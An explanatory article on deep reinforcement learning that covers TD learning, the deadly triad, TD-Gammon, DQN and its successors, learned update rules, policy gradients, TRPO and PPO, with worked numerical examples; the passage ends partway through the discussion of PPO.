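# Deep Reinforcement-Learning Agents: From Atari to AlphaZero and MuZero

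## What is a deep reinforcement-learning agent?

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and stores what it learns in a neural network. The program is called the *agent*, and what it acts on, such as a video game, a board game or a simulated body, is its *environment*. In supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, each training example includes the right answer. A reinforcement-learning agent gets only a number, the reward, after each action. This number is often zero for a long stretch, and the learning algorithm has to work out which of many earlier actions led to a later reward.

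The field's best-known results come from games. A backgammon program reached the level of strong human masters in the early 1990s, and a neural network learned to play Atari video games from the screen in 2013. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human Go players, four games to one. Plaat recalls in *Learning to Play* (2020) that specialists in computer games had thought even grandmaster-level Go was at least ten years away.

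### The loop and its vocabulary

Agent and environment interact in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation of the environment's state, $S_t$, and chooses an action, $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward, $R_{t+1}$, and finds itself in a new state, $S_{t+1}$. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, formalise this loop as a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, a set of rewards, and a function giving the probability of each next state and reward,

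$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_{t+1}=s',\ R_{t+1}=r \mid S_t=s,\ A_t=a\}.$$

"Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. A chess position nearly meets this requirement, but a single frame of a video game does not, because it can show where a ball is but not which way it is moving.

Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. A robot's motors therefore belong to the environment, even though they are inside its body, and so does the computation of the reward. The designer uses the reward to specify what the agent should achieve and must choose it carefully, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and still lose the game.

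A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training aims at a policy with a high expected *return*, the sum of future rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}.$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far into the future consequences affect the agent's choices. It also keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for a discount of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99.

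A good decision depends on later rewards as well as the immediate one, so most methods estimate a *value function*, $v_\pi(s)$, or a *Q-function*, $q_\pi(s,a)$. The value function gives the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Q-function gives the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. An agent with a good Q-function can choose well by taking the available action with the highest $q_\pi(s,a)$.

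### A corridor of four cells

An agent walks along a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with a door at the right-hand end. Leaving through the door from cell 4 brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other step brings 0. The discount is 0.9 and the agent always walks right. The return is 1 from cell 4, 0.9 from cell 3, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from cell 2, and 0.729 from cell 1. The Q-function also gives values for moves this agent never makes. Stepping left from cell 3 and then walking right has a value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, compared with 0.9 for stepping right.

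Each of these values is 0.9 times the value of the next cell, plus whatever reward arrives on the way. That relation is the *Bellman equation*. In words, the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[r + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\bigr].$$

For the best possible policy, the average over actions gives way to a maximum:

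$$q_*(s,a) = \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} q_*(s',a')\bigr].$$

Someone who knows $p$ can solve these equations directly. An agent that does not know it can still use them, by treating any mismatch between the two sides as an error to correct. After each step it computes the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error,

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t),$$

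and moves its estimate $V(S_t)$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way: $V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$.

Every estimate in the corridor starts at zero, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. On the first walk nothing changes until the last step, where the error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 and the estimate for cell 4 rises to 0.5. On the second walk the step from cell 3 to cell 4 has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the estimate for cell 3 rises to 0.225, even though that step brought no reward. The nonzero estimates then spread backwards one cell per walk.

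| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After walk 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After walk 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After walk 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After walk 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| True value | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Updating one estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*; Sutton and Barto describe such methods as learning "a guess from a guess". The Monte Carlo method instead waits for the end of the episode and averages the returns that followed each state. In this corridor waiting would be quicker, because nothing is random. When chance is involved, bootstrapping tends to be quicker, and a small example from their textbook shows why. Of eight episodes, one starts in state A, moves to state B without reward and ends with no reward. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. Averaging returns gives A a value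 of 0, since the only visit to A led to no reward. Temporal-difference learning, run repeatedly over the same eight episodes until its estimates settle, gives A a value of 3/4, because A led to B and six of the eight visits to B led to a reward of 1. If the process is Markov, the second estimate should predict new episodes better.

### Exploring, and learning from which data

Suppose the corridor also has a door at its left end, with a reward of 0.1, and the agent starts in cell 2. Leaving by the left door gives a return of 0.09, and leaving by the right door gives 0.81. An agent that finds the left door first, then always takes the action with the highest estimate, may never find the right-hand door. This is the tension between *exploitation*, using what has worked, and *exploration*, trying what might work better. The most common remedy, though crude, is to have the agent pick an action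 at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, and estimates that already favour left in every cell, the agent steps right one time in twenty and reaches the right-hand door in about one episode in 6,900. Each extra cell on that side makes reaching the door roughly nineteen times rarer. Mathematicians have worked on the dilemma for decades, and Sutton and Barto still call it unresolved.

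An *on-policy* method estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random exploratory steps, while an *off-policy* method can learn about one policy from data that another produced. *Q-learning*, which Watkins introduced in 1989, is off-policy because its update target, $R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a)$, uses the estimated value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it. Sutton and Barto compare it with an on-policy counterpart on a grid with a cliff along one edge, where each step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100. Q-learning finds the shortest route, which runs along the cliff edge, and its agent occasionally falls off when it explores with a random step. The on-policy method learns a longer path further from the edge and collects more reward during training. Off-policy learning still has a large practical advantage, because it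 can reuse old experience.

Methods also differ in whether they use a *model*, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. A *model-free* agent has to walk the corridor to learn what happens, while a *model-based* agent can compute the consequences beforehand. AlphaGo did this when it searched through possible continuations of a Go game.

### What the neural network adds

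The corridor needs a table with four entries. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ possible positions, by the estimate that Tesauro (1995) gives in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, and no agent will visit more than a sliver of them. A neural network replaces the table with a function, $v_w(s)$, whose output depends on a set of adjustable weights $w$. Each TD error now changes the weights,

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta_t\,\nabla_w v_w(S_t),$$

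and so changes the estimates for every state that resembles the current one, including states the agent has never seen. That is the whole point of using a network, and it is also where the trouble starts.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with an example that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1997, which has only two states. A single weight $w$ gives the first state a value of $w$ and the second a value of $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is $w = 0$. Suppose the agent updates only the first state, which leads to the second. The TD error is $\gamma \cdot 2w - w = (2\gamma - 1)w$, and for any discount above one half this pushes the weight away from zero, because raising the estimate for the first state also raises its target. With a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, $w$ grows by 8 percent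 at every update and reaches about 2,200 times its starting value after a hundred updates. On-policy learning avoids this here because the agent passes through the second state several times for each visit to the first, and those extra updates pull the weight back towards zero.

Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the *deadly triad*. Any two are manageable, but all three together can make value estimates grow without bound. This had been shown mathematically, but mostly in contrived examples, and nobody knew how often it would happen to a large network on a real task. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested 336 settings of the deep Q-network, the Atari learner that combines all three ingredients, on 57 games, running each setting three times. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount of 0.99, so no true value could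 exceed 100. With the plainest form of Q-learning, 61 percent of runs produced estimates beyond that limit, frequently above a million. Yet none diverged without bound, and the estimates typically came back down to plausible size. These results suggest that the three can be combined in practice, but they don't guarantee that doing so is safe, because the runs were short by the standards of the field and covered one family of algorithms.

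### The precedent: TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM, was an early sign that the combination could work. It was a small network that took a backgammon position as input and estimated the expected outcome. For each roll, the program compared the positions it could legally move to, about twenty of them, and picked the one with the best estimate. It played both sides. This is *self-play*, training in which the opponent is the agent itself or an earlier version of it. After each move, the algorithm nudged the previous estimates towards the new one, and at the end of the game it nudged them towards the actual result.

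The network's weights were random at first, so its play was too. Early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. Within a few thousand games, the network learned elementary tactics such as hitting exposed pieces and playing safe. A version with 40 hidden units, and no knowledge of backgammon beyond the rules and the raw board, played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Tesauro reports 200,000 training games, while Sutton and Barto report 300,000.

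The versions of TD-Gammon that challenged the world's best players relied partly on human knowledge. Tesauro added Neurogammon's handcrafted features to the input, and later a short lookahead. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading professionals, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. A few dozen games are weak evidence of skill when dice are involved, but experts also changed how they played. For some thirty years they had played certain opening rolls with a bold move called slotting, which nearly disappeared from tournaments after TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a more cautious alternative.

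Tesauro attributed much of TD-Gammon's success to backgammon itself. Dice rolls vary the positions, so the program explores without being designed to. They also help bring even random games to an end, so the program always receives a reward, and they make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next, which suits a neural network. He warned that chess and Go lack these advantages. TD-Gammon also succeeded because it avoided the off-policy part of the triad, since it learned about the policy it was playing from its own games. Even so, by Plaat's account, researchers widely regarded neural networks as too slow and inaccurate for games until 2013.

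### Why games

Backgammon also shows why games were the natural test bed. A computer can simulate the board and rules with very little computation, so an agent can get nearly unlimited experience. Tesauro contrasts this with financial trading, where a program has only a fixed amount of historical data to learn from. The score or final result of a game serves as the reward, so researchers don't have to invent one. Human players, some with a lifetime of practice, provide an independent standard of comparison.

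For two-player games that comparison is a match. For video games, where one title counts in tens and another in hundreds of thousands, researchers use the *human-normalised score*, which sets random play at 0 percent and a human tester at 100 percent:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}.$$

If random play scores 200 points in some game and the tester scores 1,200, an agent that scores 700 gets 50 percent. The measure makes different games comparable, but 100 percent means only that the agent matched that tester, who may be far from the best player. In a game where the tester barely beats random play, the denominator is small, so a modest gain in points produces a very large percentage.

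## How did a single algorithm learn Atari games from pixels?

The deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play dozens of Atari 2600 games with the same code and settings for each. Its input was the picture on the screen and its reward was the change in the score. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presented a first version from DeepMind. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), published in *Nature*, presented a larger one.

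The games came from the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform that Bellemare and colleagues built around an Atari emulator so that researchers could test one agent on many tasks. Commercial designers made the games to challenge people, with no learning algorithm in mind, which makes it harder for researchers to pick tasks that favour their own method. Before DQN, the best learning agents on the platform mostly used linear functions of hand-designed features, such as which colours appear in which part of the screen.

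### From screen to action

The emulator produces 60 frames a second, each 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours. DQN shrinks each frame it sees to an 84 by 84 greyscale image and stacks the last four, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The agent sees only every fourth frame, chooses an action, and repeats it until the next one, so it makes about 15 decisions a second. In 2013 it had to look at every third frame in Space Invaders, because the game's lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible on every fourth.

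A convolutional network turns the stack into Q-values. It slides small filters across the image, so a filter that responds to a ball in one corner also responds to it anywhere else. The 2015 version has three layers of these filters, then a layer of 512 units, then one output for each available action (4 to 18, depending on the game), with about 1.7 million weights in total. Because every action has its own output, one pass through the network computes all the Q-values. The agent then chooses *$\varepsilon$-greedily*, taking a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. During training, $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stays there.

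Each step goes into the replay buffer, a store of the most recent million, as a record of the stack, the action, the reward and the next stack. For every update the algorithm draws 32 records at random and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The discount $\gamma$ is 0.99, and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights, the *target network*, which the algorithm updates only at intervals. During training, the reward $r$ is 1 for any gain in score and −1 for any loss, so that one step size works for games whose scores differ by factors of thousands. Because of this clipping, the agent receives the same reward for a large gain as for a small one.

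Suppose a record has a reward of 1, the target network's best value for the next state is 10, and the current estimate is 9. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9 and the error is 1.9, so the update raises the estimate towards 10.9. Mnih and colleagues also limited the error to between −1 and 1, so an error of 1.9 changes the weights no more than an error of 1 would. If the game had ended at this step, the target would have been 1.

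### What the buffer and the older copy prevent

DQN contains all three parts of the deadly triad, and its designers expected training to be unstable. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a network that learned from them in order would fit one small part of the game at a time. The policy also determines its own training data. If moving left currently looks best, most new samples come from the left of the screen. If an update then makes moving right look best, the samples shift to the right, and the weights can oscillate or settle on a poor solution. Sampling at random from the replay buffer reduces both problems by mixing many situations and many past versions of the policy. The buffer also lets the agent use each step in several updates, which works because Q-learning is off-policy.

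The target network keeps the target from shifting with every update. In the example above, suppose an update raises the estimate from 9 to 9.5. The next state looks much the same on screen, so its best value rises too, from 10 to 10.5. Without a separate copy, the target becomes 1 + 0.99 × 10.5 = 11.395 and the error is 1.895, almost unchanged from 1.9. With the older copy, the target stays at 10.9 and the error shrinks to 1.4.

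In 2015 Mnih and colleagues trained agents for 10 million frames with replay and the separate target network each switched on or off, at three learning rates, and found that removing either one hurt performance. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* describes the deterioration without replay as severe. The 2013 algorithm used replay without a separate target network and did not diverge on any of its seven games, so replay was probably the more important of the two.

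### Seven games, then 49

The 2013 agent trained on each game for 10 million frames. This table lists its average scores, with human-normalised scores in the last column.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
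| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

Mnih and colleagues generously described DQN's Beam Rider result, 53 percent of the human score, as close to human performance. They attributed its three weakest results to those games requiring strategy over long stretches of time. DQN beat the earlier linear learners on all seven games. An evolutionary method with a hand-designed object detector did better on Space Invaders, scoring 1,720 points in its best game against DQN's 1,075. That method's deterministic policy got the same score every time, whereas DQN took random actions 5 percent of the time and so had to handle unfamiliar situations.

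For the *Nature* paper, the team used the same algorithm to train a separate network for each of 49 games, so no single agent could play them all. Each network trained for 200 million emulator frames, or about 38 days of play. The team chose the hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, through an informal search on five games and kept them fixed for the rest. The algorithm beat the best earlier results on 43 of the 49 games. On 29, it scored more than 75 percent of the human tester's level, the paper's threshold for "human-level". The tester was a professional but had only about two hours of practice on each game and played without sound.

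Scores varied enormously between games. Papernotes' *Nature DQN* gives 1,707.9 percent on Boxing, and 401.2 points on Breakout against the tester's 31.8. In Breakout the agent learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall, so the ball bounced behind it and destroyed the bricks from above. Its value estimate rose from about 17 to about 21 just before the ball broke through, so the network had learned to anticipate rewards and not just react to them. At the low end, Papernotes lists 2.5 percent on Private Eye and zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make many correct moves in sequence before the first reward, which random exploration almost never does. Gravitar, Frostbite, Asteroids and Ms. Pac-Man also scored near the bottom.

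### How much of this was deep learning?

Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that much of DQN's advantage came from assumptions its designers had built into the network, and less from what it learned about each game. They hand-built features for a linear learner that added three of these assumptions one at a time: a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears on the screen, several frames together reveal motion, and small clusters of pixels are often objects.

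The starting point was a set of 28,672 yes-or-no features of the form "there is a red pixel in this tile". The first addition recorded relative positions, such as a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one, anywhere on the screen. The second compared the current screen with the one five frames earlier. The third grouped touching pixels of the same colour into blobs and recorded the positions of blobs instead of pixels. Across the three versions, the average Pong score rose from 10.9 to 18.9 and then 20.1, and the Breakout score from 7.1 to 15.0 and then 46.7. The final version, Blob-PROST, has about 115 million possible features, though most never occur.

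Liang and colleagues ran their algorithm 24 times on each of the 49 games. The median run beat DQN's published score in 21 games, and the best run did so in 32. The median run reached 75 percent of the human score in 20 games, while DQN did so in 29. On an ordinary processor, their algorithm made between 56 and 300 decisions a second, depending on the game, compared with about 5 for DQN.

The comparison can't be exact, because Mnih and colleagues reported a single training run per game and used the best set of weights from that run. Liang and colleagues objected to both choices. A single run can't show how much results vary between runs, and picking the best weights hides cases where an agent improves and then collapses, as many of their own agents did on Up 'n Down. They also pointed out that DQN received game-specific help: a list of the actions that have an effect in each game, and a signal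 whenever it lost a life.

Liang and colleagues judged their method slightly worse than DQN overall, and did not dispute that DQN had combined deep networks with reinforcement learning in a seemingly stable way. They showed that on many of these games the general form of the representation matters more than the particular features a network learns. But two things weaken the case for hand-built features. Liang and colleagues knew which ideas to copy because DQN had already worked. Blobs of a single colour are also a peculiarity of early video-game graphics, so features that detect them would not carry over to camera images as a convolutional network does.

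### What the successors repaired

Over the next few years researchers fixed DQN's weaknesses one by one. The first was a bias in the maximum. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 10, and the network's estimate for each is equally likely to be 9 or 11. The larger of the two estimates averages 10.5, and with more actions the average creeps towards 11. Q-learning then passes this excess back from state to state. *Double DQN* (2015) lets the current network choose the next action and the target network value it:

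$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\bigl(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\ \theta^-\bigr).$$

The change reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. One network is an older copy of the other, so their errors are not independent. If they were, the average in the example would return to 10.

*Prioritised replay* draws records with large errors more often, then gives them smaller updates to correct for the skewed sampling. With a million records and batches of 32, uniform sampling picks any given record about once in 31,000 updates, however informative it is. On the first walk down the four-cell corridor, only the last step had a nonzero error, so updates on the other steps changed nothing.

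*Duelling networks* split the network's upper layers into two streams. One estimates the value of the state, the other how much better or worse each action is than the average, and the sum gives the Q-values:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} A(s,a').$$

In many situations the choice of action hardly matters. A dueling network estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action, so it can learn that a state is good without having to learn this for every action. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) illustrates the split with a driving game, in which the value stream responded to the road and the advantage stream responded only to cars immediately ahead. In the paper's tests, the dueling network's lead over a single-stream network grew with the number of redundant actions.

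A *distributional* agent predicts the probabilities of different returns instead of their average. An action that always returns 10 and one that returns 0 or 20 with equal chance have the same Q-value, but they are different situations, and a network that has to tell them apart gets a richer training signal. *Multi-step returns* address the slow spread of reward. The target adds up several real rewards before it falls back on an estimate:

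$$y = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_n + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_n,a';\theta^-).$$

In the corridor, a three-step target would have changed the estimates for cells 2, 3 and 4 on the first walk, whereas the one-step target changed only the estimate for cell 4. But the intermediate rewards depend on the actions the old policy took, so long stretches of old data can skew the estimates.

In 2017 Hessel and colleagues combined all five in one agent, *Rainbow*, along with a sixth that replaces $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration with noise in the network's weights. Rainbow outperformed each of its components across 57 Atari games. They then removed the components one at a time. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step returns lowered the median score most, followed by removing the distributional part, which mattered mainly later in training. Removing the duelling streams or the double estimate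 made little difference to the median, though it helped in some games and hurt in others. Hessel and colleagues suggested that the double estimate mattered little because Rainbow's distributional part confines all returns to a fixed range, which already limits overestimation. Double DQN may therefore help much more in an agent without that limit.

The next gains came from scale. *Ape-X* (2018) separated playing from learning. Hundreds of copies of the agent, some exploring more than others, played at once and filled a shared prioritised buffer, from which a single learner trained. *R2D2* (2019) kept this arrangement and added a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step and so can use events from long before the last four frames. Replay complicates this because a stored sequence starts in the middle of a game, and the memory saved with it comes from an older network. R2D2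 therefore runs the current network over the first part of each sequence to refresh the memory, and trains only on the rest. It beat the human tester on most of the 57 games, though with far more play than DQN had needed. Agent57, which built on R2D2, later beat the tester on all 57.

### Learning the update rule itself

People designed all of these repairs by hand. A 2020 paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, investigated whether a computer could find the whole update rule, including what the agent should predict. Its method replaces the usual update with a small network that processes a stretch of experience backwards. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the network's inputs as the reward, whether the episode has ended, the discount, the probability the agent gave to its action, and a set of predictions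 for the current and next states.

Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) scale this idea up in DiscoRL, which they present on their project page *disco rl* and in a *Nature* paper. DiscoRL learns at two levels. At the lower level, an agent plays a game, and a second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's outputs and rewards and produces targets for its policy and predictions. The agent moves its outputs towards those targets, much as DQN moves an estimate towards 10.9. At the upper level, the algorithm measures whether these updates increased the agent's return and adjusts the meta-network by tracing the effect back through the updates. The experience comes from a population of agents in different environments. Some of the predictions start with no meaning and acquire one only because they help agents learn. Oh and colleagues found that the discovered predictions capture information about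 events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and changes in how random the policy will be.

Disco57, the rule developed on the 57 Atari games, reached an interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of the scores) of 13.86 on those games, according to davidlxu (2026), in *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. This is about 1,390 percent of the human tester's level and higher than any earlier hand-designed rule had achieved. Because the rule was developed on these games, its results elsewhere are a better test of generality. According to the notes, it also transferred to three benchmarks not used in its development: ProcGen, which has program-generated levels, the survival game Crafter and the dungeon game NetHack. A second rule, Disco103, was developed on a wider set of environments and performed even better.

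Luo and Li (2026), in the preprint *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested whether such a rule holds up outside the single-agent setting that produced it. They gave Disco103 to agents that had to cooperate with a partner that was learning at the same time. In a short navigation task, the team's return rose by 1.07, but the partner had been compensating for the Disco103 agent, which did slightly worse than before training when paired again with its original, untrained partner. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a standard hand-designed method for teams. In the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners, and their collision rate was 13 percent, compared with 28 percent for MAPPO. These are small simulated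 tasks, and the two methods also differ in network size and in how they reuse data, although Luo and Li ran controls for some of those differences.

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) used language models to search for update rules. The models wrote rules as program code, then recombined and rewrote the better ones over ten generations. To force new ideas, the researchers banned temporal-difference errors, bootstrapping and the actor-critic design. After further tuning, the best rules were competitive with DQN and several standard algorithms. The search used five control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, and one generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors. The researchers scored each rule by its best result at any point in training, a practice Liang and colleagues had criticised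 in DQN's evaluation ten years earlier.

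## How do agents learn a policy directly, at scale and in simulated bodies?

DQN has no separate policy. It estimates Q-values and picks the largest, which works when there are at most 18 joystick actions to compare, but a robot's motor accepts any torque within a range. Policy-gradient methods train a network that outputs the action probabilities themselves, and adjust its weights so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. (Evolution strategies also search for a policy directly, but they try random changes to the weights and need no gradient.)

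### From the return to a gradient

Let $\theta$ be the weights of the policy network and $\tau$ an episode, a sequence of states and actions with probability $P_\theta(\tau)$ and return $G(\tau)$. The expected return, undiscounted here for simplicity, is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau).$$

Training needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the expected return fastest. The derivative of $\log x$ is $1/x$, so $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, and the gradient becomes an average over episodes that the agent can estimate by playing:

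$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[G(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)\bigr].$$

The probability of an episode is a product of the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,G(\tau)\Bigr].$$

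The transition probabilities have dropped out, so the agent needs no model of the environment.

This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its Spinning Up course, derives two ways to reduce the noise without changing the average. An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so $G(\tau)$ can give way to $G_t$, the return from step $t$ onwards. The algorithm can also subtract a *baseline* $b(s_t)$, any function of the state alone. The action probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and the subtracted term averages out:

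$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,b(s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Suppose a state has two actions, right with a return of 11 and left with a return of 9. The policy has a single weight that makes right more likely as it grows, and it currently picks each action half the time. With the usual logistic function, $\nabla \log \pi$ is 0.5 for right and −0.5 for left. A sample of right gives a gradient estimate of 0.5 × 11 = 5.5, and a sample of left gives −0.5 × 9 = −4.5. The average is 0.5, which correctly makes right more likely, but every sample of left pushes the policy the wrong way. The standard deviation is 5, so it takes 100 samples to reduce the standard error to 0.5, the size of the gradient. Subtracting a baseline of 10 from each return changes the estimates to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for right and −0.5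 × −1 = 0.5 for left, so a single sample of either action gives the exact gradient.

The baseline in this example is the average return from the state, which is the value function. What remains after subtracting it is the *advantage*,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = q_\pi(s,a) - v_\pi(s),$$

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Nobody gives the agent the value function, so a second network, the *critic*, learns it while the policy, the *actor*, learns from the resulting advantages.

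The critic can also shorten the wait for rewards. If its estimates were exact, the TD error $\delta_t$ would on average equal the advantage, and it depends on only one random reward and one random next state. But the critic's estimates are not exact, and its mistakes then bias the gradient. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, consider bias the worse problem, because more data reduces noise but doesn't remove bias. Their estimator blends the two extremes:

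$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage estimate is the TD error alone, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the full return minus the critic's value estimate. With a discount of 0.99 and $\lambda = 0.95$, a TD error ten steps ahead is scaled to 54 percent of its size, and one fifty steps ahead to about 5 percent.

### How far to move in one update

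The gradient shows which way to change the policy, but not how far. In supervised learning, too large a step does limited harm because the training data stay the same. In policy-gradient learning, the policy collects its own data, so a bad update leads to bad data for the next one. Reusing a batch for several updates is also risky, since the gradient formula holds only for data from the current policy. OpenAI warns in the same chapter that the quantity programmers optimise can keep improving while the policy's performance collapses.

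*Trust region policy optimization* (TRPO) limits how far the policy can move. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an estimate $L(\theta)$ of the new policy's return that uses the states the old policy visited. The estimate is accurate only while the two policies are similar. They prove that the true return is at least

$$L(\theta) - C \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}, \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

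where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the old and new policies in any state, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute size. An algorithm that maximised this bound could never make the policy worse. But for a discount of 0.99, $C$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage, which permits only minute steps. TRPO therefore maximises $L$ while keeping the *average* divergence below a fixed limit. This gives up the guarantee, although in the experiments performance still tended to rise steadily.

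TRPO needs second-order approximations that make it complicated to implement. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI, gets a similar effect from a small change to the objective. It uses the ratio between an action's probability now and its probability when the agent took it,

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t),$$

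and maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min\bigl(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer end of the range. The value of $\epsilon$ is fixed, typically at 0.2, and is unrelated to DQN's exploration rate.

Suppose an action had a probability of 0.4 when the agent took it, and earlier updates on the same batch have raised this to 0.6. The ratio is 1.5. If the advantage is +1, the unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the objective takes the smaller, 1.2. Raising the probability further would not change this value, so the gradient is zero and this sample no longer contributes to the update. The table compares this case with three others.

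| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | raises the probability |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | lowers the probability |

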